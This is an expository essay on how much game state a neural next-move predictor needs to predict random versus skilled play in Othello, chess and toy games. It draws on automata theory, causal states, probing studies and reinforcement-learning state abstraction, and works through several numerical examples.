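# Random and skilled play: how much of the game state a next-move predictor needs

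## Games as sequences of moves, and what it means to need the state

A next-move predictor is a neural network that takes in the moves of a game so far and outputs a probability for each possible next move. Researchers train such networks on written records of chess, Othello and checkers, and on turn-by-turn routes through cities, which are also sequences of moves. The records contain only the moves, not the board, rules or score. But which moves are legal depends on the board, and *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) found that the board could be read from the internal activations of a network trained only on Othello moves.

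One claim about next-move predictors is that they must track the state of the game to predict random legal play, but not to predict skilled play. State means everything about the current position that affects which moves are or will become legal, including whose turn it is. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained chess networks on random games because earlier studies had found that such networks learn the true rules better than networks trained on curated games. There are three views on the claim. The first is that it is correct, and a network can predict skilled play from less than the state. The second is that predicting skilled play takes at least as much of the state as predicting random play. The third is that next-move prediction needs only part of the state for either kind of game.

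### The rules of Othello

Othello has become the usual test case because its rules are short and it has far too many possible games to memorise. Two players, Black and White, play on an 8×8 board with a shared stock of discs, each black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, with matching colours diagonally opposite. Black moves first.

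Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place a disc so that a straight row of one or more enemy discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips the enclosed discs in every direction to that colour. Flips do not cause further flips. A disc stays on its square for the rest of the game, though it may change colour many times. A player must pass if no such placement exists, and may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither player can move, sometimes with squares still empty, and the player with more discs wins.

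A written move doesn't record which discs change colour, as the opening shows. Black's four legal first moves are C4, D3, E6 and F5, where letters are columns and numbers are rows. If Black plays C4, the white disc on D4 is enclosed and turns black. White can then reply at C3, E3 or C5. If White chooses C3, the disc on D4 turns white again. The record of these two moves is "C4, C3", which doesn't mention D4 even though the disc there changed colour twice.

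### From moves to tokens

To feed such a record to a network, researchers give each possible move a number, called a token. Li and colleagues use 60 tokens, one for each square outside the four central ones, so that A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58. The tokens don't encode the layout of the board, and the network starts from random weights, so it has to learn any relation between neighbouring squares from the games themselves. There is no token for a pass. When White cannot move, two black moves appear in a row, so counting moves is not enough to determine whose turn it is.

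*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) reduces a game of this type to a starting board, a rule that gives the legal moves on each board, and a rule that gives the new board after each move. It counts a pass as a move. The legal moves in a state are its legal-move set. After Black plays C4, this set is {C3, E3, C5}.

In chess, the state includes more than the placement of the pieces. A king that has moved and returned to its original square can no longer castle, a joint move of king and rook. A pawn may have the right to capture another pawn *en passant*, but only for one turn. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) therefore describes a position with 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the side to move, castling, *en passant* and two move counters. One of those counters, the number of the current full move, never affects legality, so it falls outside the definition of state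 given above. The notation is sparse here too, since a move such as d3c4 gives the squares a piece leaves and reaches but not the name of the piece.

In random legal play, each move is chosen from the legal moves with equal probability. In skilled play, people or programs choose moves to win or to reach a goal. Both produce a next-move distribution, which is the probability of each possible next move given the moves so far. After C4, the moves C3, E3 and C5 each have a probability of one third in random legal play, while skilled players will usually favour some of them.

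"Random" can refer to two different ways of generating games. Li and colleagues describe their synthetic games as the result of "uniformly sampling leaves" of the game tree, which means drawing whole finished games with equal probability. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes the same games as a series of equal draws among legal moves. Suppose a position has two legal moves, one leading to a single possible finished game and the other to three. Equal draws pick the first move half the time, while leaf sampling picks it a quarter of the time. Under leaf sampling, the next-move distribution depends on how many finished games each move can lead to, so the set of legal moves is not enough to determine it. The term "random legal play" covers only the move-by-move procedure.

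### What training minimises

At each point in each recorded game, the network outputs its probabilities for the next move, and the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the move played. The average of these numbers is the cross-entropy loss. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss.

Take White's three replies again, under random legal play. A predictor that gives each of them 1/3 has an expected loss of ln 3, or 1.10. One that gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a loss of 1.16. One that spreads its bets evenly over all 60 tokens pays ln 60, or 4.09, and one that gives a legal reply no chance at all pays an infinite penalty as soon as White plays it. No predictor does better than 1.10. In general, if p(m) is the true probability of move m and q(m) the predicted one, the expected loss is

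−Σ p(m) ln q(m) = −Σ p(m) ln p(m) + Σ p(m) ln [p(m)/q(m)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the moves are in themselves. The second is zero when the prediction matches the true distribution and positive otherwise. The loss therefore reaches its minimum, the entropy, only when the predictor gives the exact next-move distribution. For random legal play, that distribution assigns probability 1/n to each of the n legal moves and zero to everything else.

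Skilled play has a different entropy floor. If strong players chose the three replies 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the time (invented figures), the entropy would be 0.61. A network could then have a much lower loss on skilled games than on random ones and still be further from the best possible prediction. Chawla and colleagues face the same problem when comparing games with different numbers of legal moves, so they use a rescaled score that is 1 at the entropy floor and 0 for a uniform guess over the whole move list.

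### Sufficient statistics and partitions

Statisticians have a precise way to describe how much of the past a predictor has to keep, and a coin is enough to illustrate it.

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After n tosses and h heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After three tosses, HHT, HTH and THH all give 3/5, so only the number of heads matters, not their order. That number is a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past. The complete list of tosses is also sufficient, but it contains more than the prediction needs. A sufficient statistic is minimal if nothing more can be dropped from it without making a prediction worse. The number of heads is minimal here, because the possible counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 give different probabilities: 1/5, 2/5,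 3/5 and 4/5. The summary "mostly heads" is not sufficient, because it merges two heads with three.

How much a predictor needs to remember about past coin tosses depends on how the tosses are produced. If the coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads is 1/2 whatever the earlier results were, so the predictor doesn't need to remember any of them.

The state a predictor needs also depends on how far ahead it predicts. The chance of heads is 1/2 before any toss of the unknown coin, and 1/2 again after one head and one tail, so these two pasts are interchangeable for predicting the next toss. But if that toss is a head, the chances for the following toss become 2/3 and 3/5 respectively. A summary of the past can therefore be sufficient for the next step but too coarse for the step after it, which is why theorists also group pasts by the probabilities they give to the entire future, calling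 each group a causal state.

Dropping information about a game means treating different states as the same. A partition sorts states into groups whose members are treated this way. The next-token partition puts two states in the same group whenever they have the same set of legal moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with cumulative Connect-4. Players take turns dropping discs into the columns of an upright grid, any column with room is legal, and play continues until the grid is full. With two columns that hold two discs each, a state is the number of discs in the left and right columns, which gives nine states from (0,0) to (2,2). Both columns are open in (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Only the left is open in (0,2) and (1,2), only the right is open in (2,0) and (2,1), and the game is over in (2,2). The next-token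 partition therefore has four groups for nine states. Under random legal play, the group alone determines the exact probabilities of the next move.

### Four questions in one

The question "Does next-move prediction need the state?" has at least four meanings, and people who disagree about the answer often have different meanings in mind.

The question of how much of the game state a predictor needs can be read as asking what information exact prediction requires. The answer depends on the rules and how the players choose their moves, and does not depend on any network. It is a minimal sufficient statistic, either for the next move or for all future moves, and in simple cases one can work it out on paper.

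Another question is how much the loss rewards tracking the state. Because the loss is an average, ignoring a distinction that exact prediction requires may barely raise it if the distinction rarely comes up or hardly changes the probabilities. Vafa and colleagues consider cumulative Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a predictor that always gives every column a probability of 1/7. This predictor uses no information about the board. Under random legal play, it is still exactly right in every state without a full column, and those make up (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of all states. Where exactly one column is full, its expected loss exceeds the minimum by only ln 7 − ln 6, about 0.15. Exact prediction to the end of the game requires knowing the number of discs in each column, but learning to track these counts lowers the loss very little.

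A feature of the game is identifiable if, given unlimited data, the probability distribution of the observed sequences determines it. If no strong player ever moves the queen to a certain square in some chess position, the move may be illegal, or it may just lose the queen. Balogh and Jelasity point out that when a network is trained on high-quality games, the next-token objective does not allow it to separate illegal moves from strategically bad ones. A network could therefore predict such games perfectly while the rules remained undetermined.

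The last question is what a trained network actually represents. Training uses finite data and stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so the network may represent less than exact prediction requires, or more. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the contents of a square, from the network's internal activations. They run the network on many partial games, record the activations, pair them with the true boards, and train the probe on some of the pairs. The probe's error on the remaining pairs shows how well the property can be predicted from the activations.

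Probe results need a baseline, because some information about the moves survives almost any computation. Li and colleagues also probed an untrained network with random weights, and their two-layer probes misclassified only about 26 per cent of squares, against roughly half for always guessing "empty". The relevant figure is therefore the gap between the trained and untrained networks. A poor result can also come from unsuitable labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes, which had done badly with the labels "black" and "white", did very well with "mine" and "yours".

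Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activations. Nanda and colleagues therefore call probing correlational and test separately whether the network uses the information. They alter the activations so that the probe reads a different board, then check whether the predicted moves change to fit that board. This test can show that one particular network uses the board. Probing cannot show whether another network could have predicted the same games equally well without it, because that depends on the games.

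## The case that random legal play forces a predictor to track the state

Random legal play chooses uniformly among the legal moves, so the exact next-move distribution and the set of legal moves each determine the other. Every legal sequence of moves from the start of a game also has a nonzero chance of occurring. A predictor with the lowest possible loss must therefore get the set of legal moves right after every such sequence.

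That alone doesn't require the state, because different boards can have the same legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points this out for Othello. A predictor could treat two such boards as one and still be exactly right about the next move.

The state includes only what affects which moves are or will become legal. So for any two different states, even if both allow the same next moves, there is some sequence of moves, called a distinguishing continuation, that is legal from one and illegal from the other. Suppose two histories lead to different states, and both games then follow the same distinguishing continuation until they reach a move that is legal in only one of them. An exact predictor gives that move a positive probability in the game where it is legal and zero in the other. The moves since the two histories ended are identical, so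 the predictor must still be using something that differed between the histories.

This argument works for any way of playing in which every legal move has some chance of being played, even if the chances are unequal. When they are equal, a predictor also gains nothing from information beyond the state, such as the players' habits or the order of earlier moves, because the distribution depends only on which moves are legal.

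### The Myhill–Nerode theorem and exact prediction

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general theorem behind this argument in the late 1950s. It concerns languages, which here are sets of sequences. The language of a game is the set of all legal sequences of moves from the start, finished or unfinished. Two sequences are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. This sorts all sequences into classes, and the illegal sequences form a single class.

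The theorem connects these classes to deterministic finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read a sequence one token at a time. The current state and the next token determine the next state. Such a machine can recognise a language if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest machine that does so has exactly one state per class, and any two of its states have a distinguishing continuation. It therefore leaves out details that never affect legality. For example, all finished Othello boards share one state, whatever the score, because no move can follow any of them.

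The small version of cumulative Connect-4, with two columns that hold two discs each, illustrates the theorem. Both columns are open in (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), so the next move alone cannot separate these states, but two moves can. Of these four, "left, left" is legal only from (0,0) and (0,1), and "right, right" only from (0,0) and (1,0), which gives each state a different pattern. "Left, left" also separates (0,2) from (1,2), and "right, right" separates (2,0) from (2,1), so the four groups of the next-token partition become nine.

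Vafa and colleagues apply this to predictors with two definitions. A predictor *recovers* the automaton if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal continuations. It satisfies *exact next-token prediction* if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal single tokens. Their Proposition 2.3 is that the two conditions are equivalent.

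Recovery implies exact next-token prediction because a single token is a continuation of length one. The converse also holds. A continuation of any length is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal in the position produced by the earlier ones, because a sequence cannot become legal again after an illegal move. If the predictor is exact after every history, it gives each of those moves positive probability exactly when the move is legal, so the whole continuation also has positive probability exactly when it is legal.

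The proposition concerns only a predictor's outputs, so a lookup table of every legal game would satisfy it. No real network satisfies it strictly, because networks of the usual design give every token at least a tiny probability. (Vafa and colleagues count a token as rejected if its probability is below a threshold, usually 0.01.) Showing that a predictor tracks the state requires an assumption about how it works. Suppose it keeps a summary of the game, updates the summary using only the old summary and the new move, and predicts from the summary alone. If two histories in different states had the same summary, they would still have the same summary after every shared continuation, and the predictor would give the same probabilities even after a continuation where the legal moves differ. An exact predictor of this kind must therefore have a summary that determines the state. A transformer,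 the type of network in most of these studies, can look back at the whole list of moves each time, so this argument doesn't settle whether it must store the state at each step.

### A walk along five positions

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also use an example small enough to work out completely. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of positions numbered 1 to 5. The tokens are "left", "stay" and "right". "Left" is illegal at position 1 and "right" is illegal at position 5. At each position, all legal tokens are equally likely.

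| Position | Next token (left, stay, right) | Chance of "left, left" | Chance of "right, right" | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/13 |
| 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 3/13 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 3/13 |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 3/13 |
| 5 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/13 |

The legal next moves separate the five positions into only three groups: the left end, the right end and the middle. The legal two-move sequences distinguish all five, because someone at position 2 cannot go left twice, someone at position 4 cannot go right twice, and someone at position 3 can do either.

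The long-run share of time spent at each position is proportional to the number of legal tokens there. We can check that position 1's share of 2/13 stays the same after one more move. Half of the moves from position 1 are "stay" and a third of the moves from position 2 are "left", so the share at position 1 after the move is (2/13)/2 + (3/13)/3 = 2/13.

We can use these shares to calculate how much the position helps a predictor. Given the position, a predictor has a loss of at least 1 bit at the ends, where two tokens are equally likely, and log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, in the middle, where three are. The minimum average loss is therefore (4/13) × 1 + (9/13) × 1.585 = 1.405 bits per token. Without using the past, the best a predictor can do is predict the overall token frequencies, which are 4/13 for "left", 5/13 for "stay" and 4/13 for "right". This gives a loss of 1.577 bits per token, so using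 the past can reduce the loss by at most 0.172 bits per token.

The position carries 2.30 bits, the entropy of the five shares, while the group carries only 1.20 bits. The group is enough for the best prediction of the next token, but distinguishing positions 2, 3 and 4 can improve the prediction of the token after that. If the walker is in the middle group and then goes left, the new position could be 1, 2 or 3. A predictor that has kept only the group must average over these positions. It gives "left" a probability of 2/9, even though "left" is illegal at position 1, and gives the other two tokens 7/18 each, for an expected loss of 1.54 bits. If it had kept the position, the expected loss would be 1.39 bits.

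A predictor also cannot rely on a fixed number of recent tokens. Suppose it sees only the last ten, and all of them are "stay". Staying has probability 1/2 at the ends and 1/3 in the middle, so in the long run there is a 96 per cent chance that such a walker is at one of the ends, but the window does not show which. The best available guess is then close to 1/2 for "stay" and 1/4 for each direction. At an end, this gives an average loss of 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that knows the position. A window of ten "stay" tokens occurs only about once in 3,200 tokens, and a longer window makes the problem rarer still, but a run of "stay" can be longer than any window.

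### Causal states

The Myhill–Nerode classes depend only on which continuations are possible. Causal states are their probabilistic counterpart and group together pasts that give the same probabilities for the entire future.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe how to build causal states in stages. The first stage groups pasts that give the same distribution for the next token. The second splits these groups wherever the distribution of the next two tokens differs, the third does the same for the next three, and so on. On the five-position line, the first stage gives three groups, the second gives five, and looking further ahead changes nothing.

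Shalizi and Crutchfield prove several results about this partition. No other grouping of pasts leaves less uncertainty about the future, over any number of tokens, so the causal state is a sufficient statistic. If another grouping predicts equally well, each of its groups must lie inside a single causal state (apart from pasts of probability zero). A group that contained parts of two causal states would mix two different distributions over futures, and a mixture of different distributions has a higher entropy than its components have on average. The predictor that kept only the word "middle" left more uncertainty for this reason. The current causal state and the next token together determine the next causal state, so a predictor can update it without rereading the full history.

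They call the entropy of the causal states the statistical complexity of the process, and treat it as the average memory the best prediction requires. For the line, this entropy is the 2.30 bits calculated above.

Under random legal play, the causal states of a game coincide with its Myhill–Nerode classes. The probability of a continuation is the product of 1/m over its moves, where m is the number of legal moves at each point. Two histories in the same class have the same legal moves at every point in any continuation, so they give every future the same probability. If two histories are in different classes, some continuation is legal after only one of them, so it has positive probability after that one and zero after the other. The resemblance has a historical reason. According to *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, James Crutchfield and Karl Young based their first procedure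 for finding causal states on Nerode's way of deriving the smallest automaton.

Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems assume an endless process whose statistics stay constant over time. The line fits this assumption in the long run, but a game of Othello doesn't because it has a first and a last move. The definition of causal states still applies to Othello, and the argument in the previous paragraph uses only that definition.

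When the history doesn't reveal the position, the best predictor needs a set of probabilities over the source's hidden states, which Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call a belief state in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They describe a source that repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" knows that a random bit comes next. After "10", the next symbol could be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The next symbol is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the one following it is always 0 after "01" and is 0 only a quarter of the time after "10". In Othello and on the line, the start is known and the moves determine everything that follows, so the belief state always assigns probability 1 to the actual state.

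### Equal moves or equal games

This argument assumes that every legal move in a position is equally likely to be played. Li and colleagues describe their synthetic games as "legal but otherwise random moves", but they also mention leaf sampling, which makes all finished games equally likely and so weights each move by the number of games that can follow it.

Suppose every legal sequence of a fixed length on the five-position line is equally likely, and two tokens remain. There are 5 legal ways to finish from position 1, 8 from position 2, 9 from position 3, 8 from position 4 and 5 from position 5. At position 2, "left" leads to position 1, which leaves two options for the final token, while "stay" and "right" each leave three. The probabilities of "left", "stay" and "right" are therefore 2/8, 3/8 and 3/8. At position 3 they are 1/3 each, and at position 4 they are 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8. At position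 1, "stay" has probability 2/5 and "right" 3/5.

Making all games equally likely gives each of the five positions a different next-token distribution, whereas making all legal moves equally likely left three of them with the same one. Equally likely games would strengthen the case for tracking the state, but they would also make predictions depend on things unrelated to legality, such as how many tokens remain. With one token left, for example, the legal tokens are equally likely again. In Othello, an exact predictor would have to count the complete games that could follow each move, which is infeasible in practice.

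That difficulty also applies to generating the games, which is a good reason to think that Li and colleagues drew moves at random. In *Othello World*, the guide to the released code, likenneth directs users to download the finished synthetic games but doesn't explain how they were generated. A later paper, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes the training data as sequences of random legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report that the trained network gives each of K legal moves a probability of about 1/K, whereas training on equally weighted games would have pushed it away from equal probabilities.

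*From States to Dynamics* (2026) directly tested a released set of 990,623 synthetic Othello games. It grouped them by their opening moves and compared the moves that followed with uniform draws from the legal moves. They matched, except that E6 opened 10.78 per cent of the games instead of the 25 per cent that the board's symmetry requires, because whoever prepared the file had cut it off at 45 megabytes. The later moves matter more here because they can help tell whether the games were made by choosing uniformly among legal moves at each turn or by choosing uniformly among complete games. Symmetry makes the four opening moves equally likely under both procedures, but White's replies to C4 are not mirror images of one another, so the second procedure would generally give them unequal probabilities.

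This is good evidence that legal moves are equally likely near the start of the game. Later in the game, the test loses power because few games share the same opening. Every game in the file also runs to exactly 60 moves, while some Othello games end with squares empty. If someone removed the shorter games, moves that make an early finish likely would be slightly too rare. None of this undermines the argument for tracking the state, which only requires every legal move to have some chance of being played.

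### Exact and nearly exact prediction

Vafa and colleagues themselves raise the main objection. In cumulative Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, their predictor gives the same output for every board and is still right in more than 99 per cent of states. The game has about 10²¹ states, but its next-token partition has only 128 groups, one for each possible set of full columns, and nearly all the states are in the group with no full column.

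Random games reach crowded boards more often than a count of states suggests. A normal approximation to the column heights puts the first full column at around move 6,700 of 7,000, so the predictor gives exactly the right probabilities for about 96 per cent of the moves in a typical game. Its average loss is ln 7, or 1.946, against a minimum of about 1.923. Using all the information in the board would therefore reduce the loss by roughly 1 per cent. On the five-position line, a predictor that ignored the past had a loss about 12 per cent above the minimum.

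The two examples differ in how long a sequence it takes to tell two states apart. On the line, two tokens are enough to separate any two positions. In the tall grid, two boards with fewer than k discs in every column have the same legal moves for at least the next 1,000 − k moves. Vafa and colleagues call the sequences that are legal from both states the Myhill–Nerode interior. The Myhill–Nerode boundary consists of sequences that are legal from both states until the last move, which is legal from only one. For one pair of boards in their paper, the boundary sequences range from 4 to 30 moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not separate the boards.

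The objection doesn't refute Proposition 2.3. The constant predictor fails the proposition's condition once a column fills up, because it still gives that column a probability of 1/7. Exact prediction after every history does require the state. But no trained network is exact after every history, and the proposition doesn't establish how much of the state a nearly exact one must have.

This weakens the argument considerably. Random legal play forces a perfect predictor with unlimited data to track the state, but it only encourages a real network to do so. How strongly it does depends on the game: how soon a distinction the network ignores affects which moves are legal, how often that happens, and how much it adds to the loss. Othello is probably closer to the line than to the tall grid, since every move flips at least one disc and the colours of the discs decide which squares are legal, but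 other games played at random need not share this property.

A high rate of legal moves is also weak evidence that a network tracks the state. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whether predictors distinguish between histories that lead to different states. One of their measures, boundary recall, takes the continuations that are legal after one history but not after another, and gives the share that the predictor accepts after the first and rejects after the second. The constant predictor accepts the same continuations after every history, so its recall is zero for every pair of different states.

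Training can nevertheless preserve distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. An ideal observer of this source passes through 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's activations, across all its layers, to these belief states. Distances between the recovered belief states closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Differences in next-token odds explained the recovered distances much less well (R² = 0.31). In this source, though, forgetting a bit worsens predictions within a few tokens, as forgetting the position does on the line, whereas a disc near the bottom of a 1,000-row column may make no difference for thousands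 of moves.

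## The case that skilled play can be predicted from less than the state

The argument about random play relies on every legal move having some chance of being played. Skilled players ignore most legal moves in most positions, so a predictor of their games has to reproduce their preferences, which may depend on only part of the board. Suppose Black captures White's queen in chess and White can safely recapture. A strong player will usually recapture wherever the pawns on the far side of the board are, and whether or not White can still castle. An exact predictor of random play needs those details because they change the set of legal moves, but the recapture can usually be predicted without them.

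On this view, a predictor can do without the full state because skilled players make the same move in many different states, mistakes about moves they avoid add little to the loss, and the same sequences of moves recur across skilled games.

### States that call for the same move

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, have studied in detail which states an agent can treat as the same. They usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A state abstraction is a partition of the states, in the sense used above.

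Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the abstractions that others had proposed into five types. The same researchers summarise the scheme in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. From the finest to the coarsest, the states in one group must agree on:

1. the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next, for every action;
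2. the value of every action under every policy, where value means expected total reward;
3. the value of every action, assuming the best play afterwards;
4. the best action and its value;
5. the best action only.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the last three types of abstraction with an agent in a small grid. A state has four parts: the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Besides walking, the agent can raise the counter or the colour. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, but the penalty for raising the colour is larger the higher the colour already is, so the values of the actions depend on X, Y and the colour. The value of the best action depends only on X and Y, and the best action itself depends only on X. If the colour and the counter can each take ten values, every location has 100 states. The third type of abstraction reduces these to ten and the fourth to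 one.

With the coarsest type, an agent that knows only X can follow the best policy but may not be able to find it. Walsh and colleagues report that standard planning methods applied to the merged states can settle on a worse policy, and this happens in their grid. Planning with the first four types always leads to a policy that is optimal in the original world. The coarsest type's defect seems harmless for next-move prediction, since the players have already done the planning and the predictor only has to copy the result.

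But a predictor also has to keep its summary up to date. Suppose the walker on the line of five positions now earns a point each time it arrives at position 5. Its best policy is to go right from positions 1 to 4, and left from position 5 to come back. Grouping the positions by best action therefore gives only two groups, and the group is enough to predict the next move exactly. (Grouping them by best action and value together would keep all five apart, because positions with the same best action are at different distances from the next point.) But after the walker goes right, its previous group doesn't show whether it has reached position 5. To update the group, the predictor needs more information, which could be the position or something simpler.

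A related idea concerns models of the world instead of groups of states. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should build a model that is useful for planning, not one that reproduces its surroundings as fully as possible. They compare models through the Bellman update, which takes a function v that gives each state a number and computes

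T v(s) = Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

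If the walker's best policy on the line is the only policy in the set, a value-equivalent model has to be correct only about moving right from positions 1 to 4 and moving left from position 5. It could allow "left" at position 1, or have "left" carry the walker from position 3 to position 5, and the updates would not change. Adding more policies to the set would rule such models out. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the general point that these models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle underlies several successful programs, including MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that plans with a learned model.

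All of this work is about agents that maximise reward, whereas a next-move predictor has to match probabilities. If players always chose the single best move, the predictor would need to know only the best action in the current position. If they instead favour better moves without always finding the best, as humans surely do, the probability of each move depends on how much better or worse it is than the others. The predictor then needs something close to the third type of abstraction, the value of every action.

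Exact merging also requires strong players to choose every move with exactly the same probability in both positions, which they will rarely do in two different chess positions. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study approximate merging in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* because exact merging offers nothing when no two situations are exactly alike. The argument from merging therefore depends on approximation, and the loss determines how heavily an approximation is penalized.

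### The price of a legality error

Suppose a position has ten legal moves, and a predictor that ignores some detail of the board treats an eleventh move as legal. Under random legal play, each legal move has a probability of 1/10, but the predictor gives each one 1/11. The extra loss is log₂(11/10), or 0.138 bits.

Now suppose an expert plays one of the ten moves with probability 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. The predictor again counts one illegal move as legal, so it gives the favourite move the correct 0.9 but spreads the 0.1 over ten moves instead of nine. This increases the loss only when the expert plays one of the nine, so the average extra loss is 0.1 × log₂(10/9), or 0.015 bits, about a ninth of the extra loss under random play. In general, if k legal moves share a probability of ε equally, adding one illegal move to them raises the average loss by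 ε log₂((k + 1)/k). In this example, the extra loss would be 0.076 bits if the favourite had a probability of 0.5, and 0.0015 bits if it had 0.99.

A predictor can also make the opposite mistake and treat a legal move as illegal. Suppose it gives one legal move a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest of that move's true probability among the other legal moves. Under random play, it loses 0.53 bits on average. Under expert play, if the move is one of the expert's nine rare ones and the rest of its probability goes to the other eight, the average loss is 0.025 bits.

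These numbers also measure how quickly evidence builds up against a mistaken predictor. Each time the situation comes up, the move played favours the correct predictor by an average of 0.138 bits in random games and 0.015 bits in the expert's games. Reaching odds of about 1,000 to 1 requires 10 bits, which takes about 73 such positions in random games and about 660 in the expert's.

However, skilled play reduces the loss from a legality error only when the error concerns a move the expert avoids. If the ignored detail changes which move is the favourite, and the predictor swaps the probabilities of the favourite and one of the rare moves, the extra loss is 5.6 bits, far more than either legality error adds under random play. Under skilled play, ignoring a detail adds little loss if the detail doesn't affect the choice of a good move. How much this reduces the loss in a real game depends on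 how many details are like that, which can't be determined from this arithmetic.

Tracking the board also takes up a network's capacity. Li, Hopkins and colleagues' Othello network, Othello-GPT, carries all its information from one layer to the next in 512 dimensions. Nanda estimates that the board takes up 128 of them, two for each square, and notes that the network must work out the board for every point in the game in parallel, in only about five layers. Nanda considers this a reasonable use of capacity for a network whose only task is to predict legal moves. Crude heuristics would probably need much less capacity and work tolerably well, and Nanda remarks that the network that learned from good play seems to have "a much worse world model". If the accuracy a network gains from the full board falls by a factor of nine while the computation needed to track the board stays the same, a network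 of limited size has more to gain from using its capacity for something else.

### Repeated openings and recent moves

Skilled games also overlap far more than random ones. If there are again ten legal moves at every turn, two random games from the same start share their first ten moves with a probability of one in ten billion. If both sides play like the expert who chooses a favourite move with probability 0.9, two games agree on each move with a probability of 0.9² + 9 × (0.1/9)², or 0.811, and share all ten with a probability of 12 per cent. A single stored sequence of the ten favourite moves would match the first ten moves of 35 per cent of such games. A predictor can use that sequence by comparing lists of moves, without tracking the board. In the extreme case, where both players follow one fixed strategy with no variation, there is only one game to predict, and in Othello a list of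 at most 60 moves contains it.

Real players vary more than this, and most games eventually leave the stored openings. Even then, recent moves still help predict the next one. In chess, a recapture lands on the square where the previous capture landed, and the last token contains that square. A player who has started moving a piece across the board will often continue on the next turn.

The walker on the line shows that a few recent moves can be enough to predict skilled play. An expert starts at position 1 and goes right whenever that is legal, otherwise left. The record is four "right" tokens, then "left" and "right" alternating forever. After the four opening moves, the last token therefore determines the next one. A predictor that sees the last four tokens predicts every move correctly, because four "right" tokens in a row occur only once, at the end of the opening. Under random play,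 no fixed number of recent tokens is enough.

The five positions still have five different futures when the expert plays, so an exact predictor has to tell them apart during the opening. But the expert passes through positions 1, 2 and 3 only once and then alternates between 4 and 5, so in the long run the best prediction requires 1 bit of memory, compared with 2.30 bits for random play.

This expert always plays its preferred move, which makes the example unusually favourable. A more realistic expert might play the preferred move nine times in ten and otherwise pick one of the other legal tokens at random. The table gives each walker's lowest possible long-run loss, in bits per token, for a predictor that uses nothing from the past, one that uses only the last token, and one that uses the exact position.

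| Walker | Nothing from the past | Last token only | Exact position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.577 | 1.565 | 1.405 |
| Expert who slips one time in ten | 1.307 | 0.699 | 0.520 |
| Expert who never slips | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under random play, the last token provides only 7 per cent of the improvement that knowing the position makes possible, compared with 77 per cent for the expert who slips. A predictor of this expert can therefore achieve most of the possible improvement with a rule that involves no line or positions.

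The table also shows a limit to this view. With the expert who slips, knowing the exact position instead of only the last token still saves 0.179 bits, slightly more than the 0.160 bits it saves under random play. A slip can take the walker back to position 3, and the "right" that follows then leads to position 4 instead of the end of the line. The expert moves differently from these two positions, even though the last token is the same. The rule based on recent tokens therefore covers a larger share of what can be predicted than it does under random play, but the amount it misses is no smaller.

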